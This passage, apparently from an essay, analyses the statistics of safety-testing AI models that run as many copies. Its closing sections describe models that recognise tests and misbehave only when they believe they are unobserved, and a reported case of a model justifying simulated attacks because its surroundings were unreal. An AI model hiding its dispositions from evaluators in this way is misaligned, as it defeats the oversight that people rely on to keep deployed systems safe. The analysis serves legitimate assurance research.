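The same mechanism can deliver a new fault to every copy. If a repair introduces a harmful disposition, all thousand of the plant's copies become faulty as soon as it installs the update. Human retraining rarely spreads a change, good or bad, so thoroughly. Changes outside the weights can have the same effect. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a company that builds many agents on one platform, where a compromised tool or overly broad permissions would affect all of them at once. Testing each agent separately could miss the shared fault.

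Companies can reduce this danger by releasing an update to a few copies first, but how well that works depends on whether copies meet the trigger independently or all at once. In the earlier example, each of 100,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a trigger on any day. Suppose 1,000 of them run the update for ten days. If the copies meet the trigger independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails during the trial. If the trigger is a public event that reaches all of them on one day in 10,000, the chance that it occurs during the trial is only 0.1%.

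Frequent updates also limit how much evidence builds up. A developer that tests each monthly version a million times never has more than a million test runs on the current version. Results from earlier versions still help if the update changed little, but someone has to justify that assumption. The 1% chance of a bad draw may also apply again with each larger retraining.

### Very low failure rates

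Some systems need much lower failure rates than those discussed so far. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure. At a minute per run, one copy would take about 5,700 years. Replication makes the computing much more practical, because 10,000 copies working in parallel would finish in about seven months.

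The tester still has to find the tasks. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, repeating a task gives at most as much information as two independent runs, so the tester needs at least 1.5 billion different tasks. A computer could generate that many, but tasks from the same few templates are themselves likely to be correlated. All of them would also leave out rare situations that nobody thought to include.

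Kaur finds a similar limit for a fixed number of prompts. If 100,000 approximately independent prompts produce no failures, that result can halve the odds of a given failure rate, compared with half that rate, only if the rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, adding more prompts of the same kind is impractical, and the case for safety needs other evidence. In the same paper, Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

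Bayesian statistics offers a way to include that other evidence. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it after the test. Suppose all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $n$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

So 10,000 clean runs give only about even odds of 10,000 more. The chance that the next million are all clean is about 1%.

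This answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common assumption for an assessor who claims to know nothing gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of another $n$ clean runs from 50% to 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and that deliberately cautious figures may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends that assessors state what they actually believe.

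An assessor may have only one belief worth defending. For example, someone who has studied how a developer trained a model may be 90% confident that it lacks a certain disposition, and therefore has a failure propensity of zero, but have no idea how often it would fail otherwise. A conservative Bayesian calculation accepts the 90% and chooses the worst possibility for the rest. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, the highest expected failure rate after $n$ clean runs is

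$$\max_p \; \frac{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and 10,000 clean runs, this is about 4 in a million. With $\theta = 0.5$, it is about 28 in a million, and assuming that all rates are equally likely gives about 100 in a million. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, so an assessor who overstates it gets a more reassuring result than the test justifies.

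The calculation also shows that a short test provides little evidence about a long period of use. For the assessor who began with 90% confidence, the chance of at least one failure in the next million runs could still be 9.5% after 10,000 clean ones. The worst case is a fault that acts about once in 200,000 runs, because the test would almost certainly miss it and it would almost certainly cause a failure in the next million runs. To reduce the initial 10% doubt much further, the assessor needs a longer test, a test that provokes the fault more often, or better evidence about the model's inner workings.

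### Tests that the model can recognise

All these bounds assume that test runs resemble runs in service. An operational profile can help testers choose tasks in the right proportions, but a simulated shift may still differ from a real one in ways that a model can detect. For instance, the people in the simulation may reply too neatly, or the files may all have the same date.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the test may either understate or overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its simulated attacks on the grounds that its surroundings were not real, which would make a test overstate the danger. A tester therefore cannot simply add a safety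 margin to the measured rate.

The worst case for the plant is a model that sets the valve wrongly in condition C, but only when it concludes that it is not in a test. If it recognises every test, its failure propensity in tests is zero, the same as for a sound model. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then

$$P(n \text{ clean runs} \mid \text{disposition}) = P(n \text{ clean runs} \mid \text{no disposition}) = 1$$

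Both kinds of model are certain to pass, so passing any number of runs gives no reason to favour one over the other. The rule of three still correctly bounds the failure rate in tests, but it does not bound the rate in service. Correcting for repeated tasks does not change this, and testing ten models may not help either, because they could all pass for the same reason. The conservative calculation would leave the assessor's doubt at 10%.

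Using several methods of testing does not necessarily help either. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits how much all the methods together can reveal. A benchmark, an interview and an attempt by skilled testers to provoke bad behaviour would then share the same fault. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves more generally that no finite assessment can exclude an adversary that interferes with a system's behaviour only after the system is approved.

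People also behave differently when observed, and control-room crews know when they are in a simulator. But if a thousand operators acquired their habits separately, some who cut corners in private would probably be careless enough to do it in a test too. Copies of a model share the same dispositions, so if one cut corners only when unobserved, they all would, and tests would miss the problem in every copy.

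Tests regain some value if the model does not always recognise them. Suppose it mistakes a share $u$ of $n$ tests for real use, and that these include the condition that triggers the fault. If all the tests are clean, the bound on its failure rate in that condition is about

$$\frac{3}{nu}$$

With 10,000 tests and $u = 1\%$, only 100 tests count, and the bound is 3%. If $u$ is 1 in 10,000, only one test counts, which gives almost no bound. Testers can't easily measure $u$, because a model that hides its behaviour in tests may also hide that it has recognised them. Making tests more realistic should raise $u$, but repeating tests that the model already recognises does not tighten the bound.

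Records from actual service avoid this problem because every run is real, and monitoring can catch a disposition that shows up in a few copies at a time. Monitoring may come too late if the disposition shows up only after a rare public event, because all the copies could fail before anyone has seen a failure.
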